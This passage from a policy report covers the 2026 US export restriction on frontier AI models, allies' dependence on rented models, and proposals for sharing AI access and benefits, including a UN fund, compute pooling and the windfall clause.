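Other OpenAI customers had to wait for a new model, whereas Anthropic's customers lost one they already had. A delay is usually easier to cope with, since nobody has built anything on the new model yet. But a bank that needs the best available defence is in much the same position either way, because it has to use an older model.

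Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported problem, though the safeguard also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report misuse. The government later lifted its restriction on GPT-5.6 as well, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues.

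Many foreign organisations did not get access to Mythos 5 immediately after the controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international partners. In early July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Washington as deciding which allies could use models of this kind. The European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access only in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026).

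### Access for "trusted partners"

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the order and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly for defence against cyberattacks. These partners could have been countries or companies. Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the summit ended with a promise of closer coordination and a request for officials to study the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs. Access has since come case by case, as the EU agency's long negotiation shows.

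At the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The order lasted less than three weeks, which fits their argument, though Anthropic's concessions may explain its end just as well.

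The threat of losing customers protects some countries more than others. France spends enough on technology that American companies would miss its business, and it has some AI developers of its own, while Malawi has neither advantage. Losing customers would also mainly hurt the companies, but the government decides whether to restrict access. Fortune (2026) lists another possible shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

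A list of trusted partners would make access more predictable for the countries on it, but they would still depend on the United States, which could remove them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, and that the White House now judges allies by how they help the United States win the AI race. Omran Sharaf, a foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to take part in the process, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. His proposal would reduce their dependence more than a place on an American list would, because they would have some influence over the rules, but it would not help countries that are not considered strategic partners.

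### China's offer

On the last day of the G7 summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global organisation for cooperation on AI. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) contrasts this invitation with the G7's talks and notes that China was also offering cheap or free models. China had proposed the organisation in 2025, before the June order, but the order made the invitation more attractive.

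Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August. China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Spread evenly over the 37 members, that would be about 135 places each, which is enough to help a small ministry but not to train a workforce.

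WAICO's stated aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair is too general to guarantee any member a model or a chip. For a country worried about another shutdown, China's published weights are more useful than its new organisation, because nobody can recall the weights. But China could stop its companies from publishing the next version, and a hospital that rents a Chinese model from a Chinese company depends on its supplier much as Anthropic's customers do.

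### National systems and cheaper backups

European governments were already trying to depend less on American technology. Shortly before the June order, the European Commission had announced plans for very large computing centres, which it calls AI "gigafactories", and proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies. But while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments planned to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

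According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, by October some governments wanted their own national models and others wanted to pool their resources, but many had not yet taken serious action. The June order gave governments a reason to prepare, but it can't have reduced the cost of building a frontier model.

A data centre in Europe would not by itself have helped. The order would not have affected an open-weight model running there, but software that called Fable 5 over the internet would have stopped working on 12 June.

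Most organisations need a backup more than they need a national frontier model. Suppose a hospital group loses $10,000 a day if it has no AI, but only $2,000 a day if it can switch to a weaker model on its own machines. An 18-day shutdown would cost it $180,000 without the backup and $36,000 with it. If the group expects such a shutdown once every six years, the backup is worth up to $24,000 a year. A government could multiply this by the number of hospitals it runs and still get far less than the price of training a frontier model. The calculation is different for an intelligence agency, which may have no adequate substitute.

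### Stopping a service and stopping a delivery

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the weights of the leading closed models stay on servers in the United States, and that customers abroad get only access to the models' capabilities. A customer who rents a model therefore loses it if access is cut off, whereas a country under a chip embargo keeps the chips it already has.

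| What the customer depends on | What is left after a cut-off | When the loss begins |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | The chips | Over years, as they age |
| Gas from a pipeline | Gas in storage | After days or months |
| Satellite images | Old images | Immediately |
| A rented AI model | Work that the model has already done | Immediately |
| A downloaded AI model | The model | When the customer needs a newer one |

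The damage from a cut-off depends on whether a customer uses AI to make something lasting or needs it continuously. A power company that used Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in May still had the repair in June, but a company that relied on the model to monitor its network around the clock would have lost nearly all the benefit.

Gas is a closer comparison than chips because people use it continuously and the supplier can shut it off. In January 2009, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine stopped the flow of Russian gas through Ukraine for about two weeks. Bulgaria and Slovakia had few other sources, so factories closed and some homes went without heating. Afterwards, European countries built connecting pipelines and prepared to send gas in either direction. They could do this because gas from Norway burns much like gas from Russia. AI models differ more from one another, but customers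 can switch between them without building pipelines.

Access to satellite services, like access to AI, can be withdrawn immediately. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it provided through a government programme, and restored it within days. Until 2000, it also deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate worldwide. The European Union later built its own navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid relying on a signal under American military control.

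The same is true of ordinary software that runs online. Adobe could have withdrawn its photo-editing software, a fairly ordinary product, from a whole country in a day. In 2019, it told its Venezuelan customers that it would close their accounts to comply with American sanctions, but it changed course three weeks later when the American government gave it a licence.

A company can withdraw AI from everyone at once because of the way it supplies the model, not because of intelligence itself. This is possible with a rented model, but not with flour or a downloaded model. AI may be special in the variety of work that could stop together. A country that loses satellite images still has its accountants and medical records, but if it loses a rented model that sorts hospital referrals, checks bank software and drafts government letters, all of that work stops at the same time.

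Future restrictions may also be narrower than the June order. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not an attempt to cut off Europe, since Americans lost the models too. Their loss may have helped foreign users, because American customers also had reason to want the models back. If AI companies start to verify nationality, the government could exclude foreigners without inconveniencing American voters, and that restriction might last much longer.

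### Dependence and harm

The June 2026 order made no exception for allies, and Anthropic complied within hours. This one episode proved that the United States can quickly cut off an ally's access to a commercial model. Before it, a minister in Seoul or Berlin might have thought that the United States would never do so, or that a company would need months to comply. But a single case, in a year of tense relations between Anthropic and the administration, is a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen.

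The episode is even less useful for measuring harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which implies that Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview. Customers lost the newest model for less than three weeks and still had the next best one.

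The American models may have been only slightly better than the alternatives for some purposes. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that, just as the controls ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. A close substitute reduces the harm to people who lose access, but it also weakens the security argument for cutting them off.

CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders. This is likely, but the number of days without access isn't enough to tell how much harm it did. Suppose a power company finds ten serious flaws a day with the newest model and seven with an older one. After 18 days, it has missed 54 flaws. If it finds them in July before any attacker does, it has lost only time. If an attacker finds one first, the shutdown might have caused a blackout.

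The daily harm of a cut-off changes as it goes on, so no one can estimate the harm of a year by multiplying the harm of 18 days by twenty. A longer cut-off gives customers time to find another supplier, which lowers the daily harm. But a firm that has already dismissed the people who used to do the work may cope for a week and then start to lose clients.

More than 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while the EU's agency waited until September. Researchers could compare how quickly organisations with early and late access repaired the same published flaws, and how many suffered attacks in the meantime. They would need to account for the government's choice of who came first, which probably favoured organisations that already had strong defences.

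## Proposals for sharing access or benefits

A government or company that wants to share AI can give others models, the compute to run them, money, or a say in decisions about AI. Most proposals are ways to satisfy a claim to access or benefits, so they mainly address the question of fair access. But the choice between them also depends on whether AI is an ordinary commodity, because money can replace a model only if the recipient can use it to buy one.

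### Motives for sharing

Clare and colleagues, in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, group the motives for sharing into development, technological self-determination and geopolitics. Self-determination here means a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Geopolitical motives include winning allies and customers, and persuading other countries to cooperate on safety.

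A donor's motive affects what it gives. Suppose the American government has $100 million to spend in Kenya. To reduce poverty, it could pay for rural internet connections and a model that advises farmers. To help Kenya manage without foreign companies, it could train engineers and buy chips for a Kenyan university. To keep out Chinese competitors, it could subsidise subscriptions to American models. If safety is its main worry, it could offer a frontier model on condition that Kenya secures its data centres against theft.

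Even rival countries sometimes have reason to share. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that helps prevent satellites from colliding. An AI system that detects disease outbreaks early might be worth sharing for a similar reason, because an epidemic in one country endangers the rest.

Sharing the benefits could also make countries less likely to race, since a country that expects part of the winner's gains loses less by coming second. However, Clare and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself may have the opposite effect. A country far behind may not bother to race, but it might start if outside help gave it a chance of winning.

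### Models and compute

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some sales and all control over the copies, but nobody has to choose the recipients or run a programme. Engineers elsewhere can adapt the model to local needs, which is a core part of India's national AI plan. Users still have to pay for computing. Clare and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading closed model, a million tokens in and a million out, cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. An open model at a quarter of the price would still have cost about 4%, twice the UN's affordability limit of 2% of income.

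Companies that keep their weights private can charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI introduced a limited ChatGPT subscription in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. Such discounts can be profitable if the customers would not have paid full price. But the larger the discount, the more people in rich countries will disguise their location to get it.

Countries can also pool compute. Suppose ten countries each need 100 chips for one month a year to adapt models to their languages. They could take turns using 100 shared chips, with two months to spare, instead of buying 1,000 chips that would sit idle for eleven months a year. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shares its particle accelerators among its members in a similar way. Pooling works less well in an epidemic, when all ten countries may need the chips in the same month.

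A donor could instead pay for time on a commercial cloud service. The recipient then needs no building or power supply, and the cloud company can look for signs that someone is training a dangerous model. But the paid time runs out, while a country that receives chips can use them for years. Either gift is of little use without engineers. Clare and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, so a compute programme may have to pay salaries too.

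### The proposed UN fund

The UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a global AI fund in 2024. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how it could work. The fund would focus on countries with weak infrastructure, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, each country would acquire a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, compute and data to adapt existing models, along with a strategy and a role in international discussions. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund could release money as a country reached agreed targets.

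The report suggests starting with $1–3 billion. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set the target at $3 billion in a speech in India in February 2026. Split evenly among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, $3 billion would be about $33 million per country. With that, a country could buy several clusters able to run Kimi K3, at about $2.4 million each, and have most of the money left for staff, data and electricity, but it could not train a frontier model.

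The UN expects the minimum capacity to be similar in size in every country at first, which favours small countries. An equal grant of $33 million would come to about $3,000 per person in Tuvalu and 25 cents per person in Ethiopia. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a small country also needs a data centre and trained officials, but Ethiopia would need far more money to reach the same share of its people.

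All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The UN compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments such as France's made that charge compulsory for passengers, whereas a platform could stop donating in a bad year.

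### A guaranteed minimum and a legal right

A fund for governments doesn't guarantee individuals access to AI. In 2024, Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate. Anyone who had no use for AI could sell their share, so for them the scheme would work much like a cash payment. The poorest people would also have the strongest reason to sell, so the scheme might raise their incomes without giving them much access to AI.

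A minimum service would instead guarantee the use of a model. Estonia began a version of this for schools in 2025, with a programme designed to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils free AI tools in its first year and to train their teachers. Extending such a guarantee to poor countries would be expensive. Even at $1 per person per month, serving the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, many of whom would first need an internet connection, would cost about $8.4 billion a year, almost three times the UN fund's one-time target.

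The guarantee also has to specify how good the free model must be. A fixed standard soon becomes outdated, while a rule that the free model may be no more than a year behind the best one keeps pace with progress. But if capability doubles every six months, a year-old model has only a quarter of the best model's capability. That may be enough for writing a letter but too little for a court case against someone with the newest model.

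A legal right to a minimum level of access would let people enforce it, but some rights concerning computers don't guarantee access. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state government's power to restrict people's use of their own computing equipment, but doesn't entitle anyone to equipment. Finland, by contrast, has given residents a right since 2010 to a basic internet connection at a reasonable price, which designated companies must supply. The minimum speed was originally 1 megabit per second, and the government has since raised it.

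A right to AI on the Finnish model would require a government to name a supplier, a price and a standard of quality. A government can't force a foreign company to serve its citizens for long, because the company can leave. Guaranteeing access to an open model run on domestic servers would be safer, and the law could exclude dangerous capabilities from that guarantee.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The rates would rise with profits, as in a progressive income tax, but the thresholds would be percentages of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

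Suppose world output is $120 trillion, close to its present level, and one company earns $3 trillion in profit in a year.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| From $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| **Total** | | **$370.8 billion** |

Divided among the world's 8.3 billion people, this comes to about $45 each, enough for just over two months of a $20 monthly subscription. If a trust gave the money only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $530, which could greatly improve a household's finances.

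The amount depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If three companies earned $1 trillion each, none would reach the 20% rate. Each would owe $8.8 billion, for a total of $26.4 billion, or about $3 per person. That is 93% less than if one company earned the full $3 trillion. Honest competition alone could cause this drop, and a company could also split itself up to owe less, unless the contract counted related firms together.

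O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs little if companies make it early. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low cost also helps the promise satisfy American company law, under which directors may donate if they reasonably expect the company to benefit. But the cost rises with the chance of success, so a company that now put that chance at 10% would be giving up ten times as much.

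*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models another possible advantage of the clause, which is that companies have less reason to take risks for a smaller prize. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises a company's chance of earning $3 trillion by one percentage point. The expected gain is $30 billion without the clause and about $26 billion with it. If the company expects the resulting accidents to cost it $28 billion, the clause is enough to make it run the test. The paper assumes that all competitors sign, and the clause would not reduce the incentive to take risks for a company that refused.

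Governments could tax the profits instead. They can compel payment, and voters can remove them if they waste the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but note that a country usually spends its taxes on its own people, while a clause could send money abroad. An international body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, an option in Clare and colleagues' report. If the body owned 2% of a company that paid out its whole profit, it would receive $4 billion from a profit of $200 billion, compared with $0.8 billion under the clause. It would receive $60 billion from a profit of $3 trillion, less than under the clause, so the clause is better insurance against one company's extreme success.

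### A say in decisions

Countries may care more about the rules that determine what they can buy than about a payment. Clare and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major international AI initiatives. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries that participated in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

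Taking part in a discussion doesn't give a country control over the outcome. A stronger form of participation would give countries votes on safety standards, or a right to a hearing before another government cut off their access. The United States opposes moves in this direction. At a Security Council meeting in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift towards "global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

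Buyers can ask for some control over AI models without a global institution. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to require, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that would let them cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. This would protect Barbados from an agent that attacked its banks, but it would not stop a supplier from withdrawing a useful agent.

### Four standards and the danger of misuse

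| Scheme | Equality | Sufficiency | Priority to the worst off | Reward by contribution | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Same file for all, but unequal hardware | Only for people who can afford to run them | Weak | Weak: free to contributors and others alike | High for dangerous models, and irreversible |
| Subsidised compute | Depends on who qualifies | Good for users with staff and power | Strong if reserved for poor countries | Weak | Moderate: a cloud company can monitor use |
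| UN fund | Similar grants per country, unequal per person | A floor for countries, not for each person | Strong between countries | Weak | Low |
| Minimum service | Equal floor, unequal above it | Strong | Good if it reaches people offline | Weak | Low if the supplier blocks dangerous uses |
| Legal right | Equal in law | As good as the legal minimum | Weak unless poor states get help | Weak | Depends on the exceptions |
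| Windfall clause | Equal if everyone gets the same sum | Weak unless profits are enormous | Strong if the poorest get the money | Possible but hard to calculate | Low: it transfers no models |
| A say in decisions | Equal if each country has one vote | Indirect | Strong only if poor countries gain real influence | Weak | Depends on what they decide |

These schemes give the least support to rewarding people by contribution. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing partly as compensation for the labour and creativity behind AI, including training data that people produced over centuries. A trust that took this literally might pay people by the amount of text in their language. English speakers would then receive far more than Lao speakers, who have little text online and, on average, lower incomes. Equal payments would avoid this but abandon the idea that larger contributors deserve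 more.

Sharing money rates best in the safety column, although a government can spend the money on chips. Publishing weights already reaches the most countries but rates worst on safety, so the case for it depends on how dangerous the model is. A system that translates farm advice into Luganda poses little danger, so its developer has no safety reason to keep the weights private.

### Promises that are hard to enforce

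Most of the large benefits lie in the future, and no court can force a powerful country to deliver them. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, according to Clare and colleagues. Companies can also abandon their commitments. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, an arrangement similar in spirit to a windfall clause. It dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares.

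Suppose a leading power offers a country $1 billion a year for ten years to give up a risky AI project worth $4 billion. If there is a 30% chance each year, including the first, that the payments stop for good, the offer is worth only about $2.3 billion and the country should refuse. If the leading power instead deposits $3 billion of the same total with a neutral bank at the start and spreads the other $7 billion over the ten years, the offer is worth about $4.6 billion and the country has a reason to accept.

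Early and irreversible transfers are therefore the best answer to the credibility problem. The recipient keeps shares, chips and published weights even if relations worsen. This also makes such transfers riskier for the giver, who can't take them back if the recipient breaks the agreement. The two sides can reduce this risk by trading in small steps, such as a few hundred chips for a first inspection. But no arrangement gives much protection against a country whose AI makes it so powerful that it no longer fears retaliation.

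### Sharing that changes the balance of power

Leading states have the strongest reason to withhold AI when access to it matters most. A vaccine or a cash payment helps the recipient without greatly changing its ability to compete with the giver. Unrestricted access to a frontier model may change that ability a great deal, and a government that values its lead will see this as a drawback even if the recipient is friendly.

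One partial solution is to share technology that helps the recipient more than it threatens the giver, such as software that repairs security flaws or a narrow model for diagnosing tuberculosis. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications of this kind, which they consider promising and low-risk. This is sensible for clinics, but it won't satisfy a country that objects to inequality of power and wants sharing to change the balance. A leading state would probably agree to that only in return for something it badly needs, as nuclear powers did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

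### Aid that deepens dependence

If a country comes to rely on a free foreign model, the provider could demand votes or contracts by threatening to withdraw it. Clare and colleagues describe a more cynical possibility, in which a leading state restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then presents relaxing the restriction as "sharing". The trusted-partner arrangements of 2026 could work this way, whatever their purpose.

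Donors can reduce dependence by paying for things that remain useful with any supplier, such as electricity, trained engineers and recordings of local languages. They can also let the recipient choose among suppliers, although a government that gives aid to promote its own companies will be reluctant to do so. Refusing help doesn't necessarily bring independence, because people may buy the same foreign service at full price.

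### Genetic resources and outer space

Tech Policy Press points out that countries in the Global South supply genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as pandemic medicines. Payments for sharing benefits have often been tiny. An international treaty on crop genes, in force since 2004, requires some companies to pay a share of their sales if they develop seeds from its shared collections. The first payment, in 2018, was about $119,000. The 1979 Moon Agreement calls for countries to share the benefits of the Moon's resources equitably, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

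A sharing scheme for influenza did better. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, countries agreed that companies using the organisation's flu network would help pay for it, and that vaccine makers receiving samples would promise to supply part of their output in a pandemic. The companies contribute a modest but regular $28 million a year.

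Indonesia had something that the companies needed. Poor countries will have less to bargain with in AI, because developers have already collected much of the data they want. India is an exception, since it is one of the largest markets for American AI companies and could make access to its customers conditional on terms that also cover poorer countries. Tech Policy Press suggests studying whether India could lead such an effort. Malawi could not bargain this way alone, but a group of African countries negotiating together might.

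### Money and laws in place by late 2026

Governments have put far more money into computing for their own researchers than into sharing it. The United States, Britain and the European Union all run public programmes that supply compute, mainly to users in rich countries. American export finance for AI in low- and middle-income countries came to only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

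In 2025, an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. The United Nations warned that year that several new AI funds had no clear source of money, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from them. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million to a partnership for wider access to AI, but the pledge doesn't show how much money reached recipients.

The UN fund was still a proposal at the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, five weeks before Guterres was due to leave office. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* progress page lists one milestone as complete, the submission of a report on ways to pay for a fund. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated training and research centres for a related network, and promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund "shortly".
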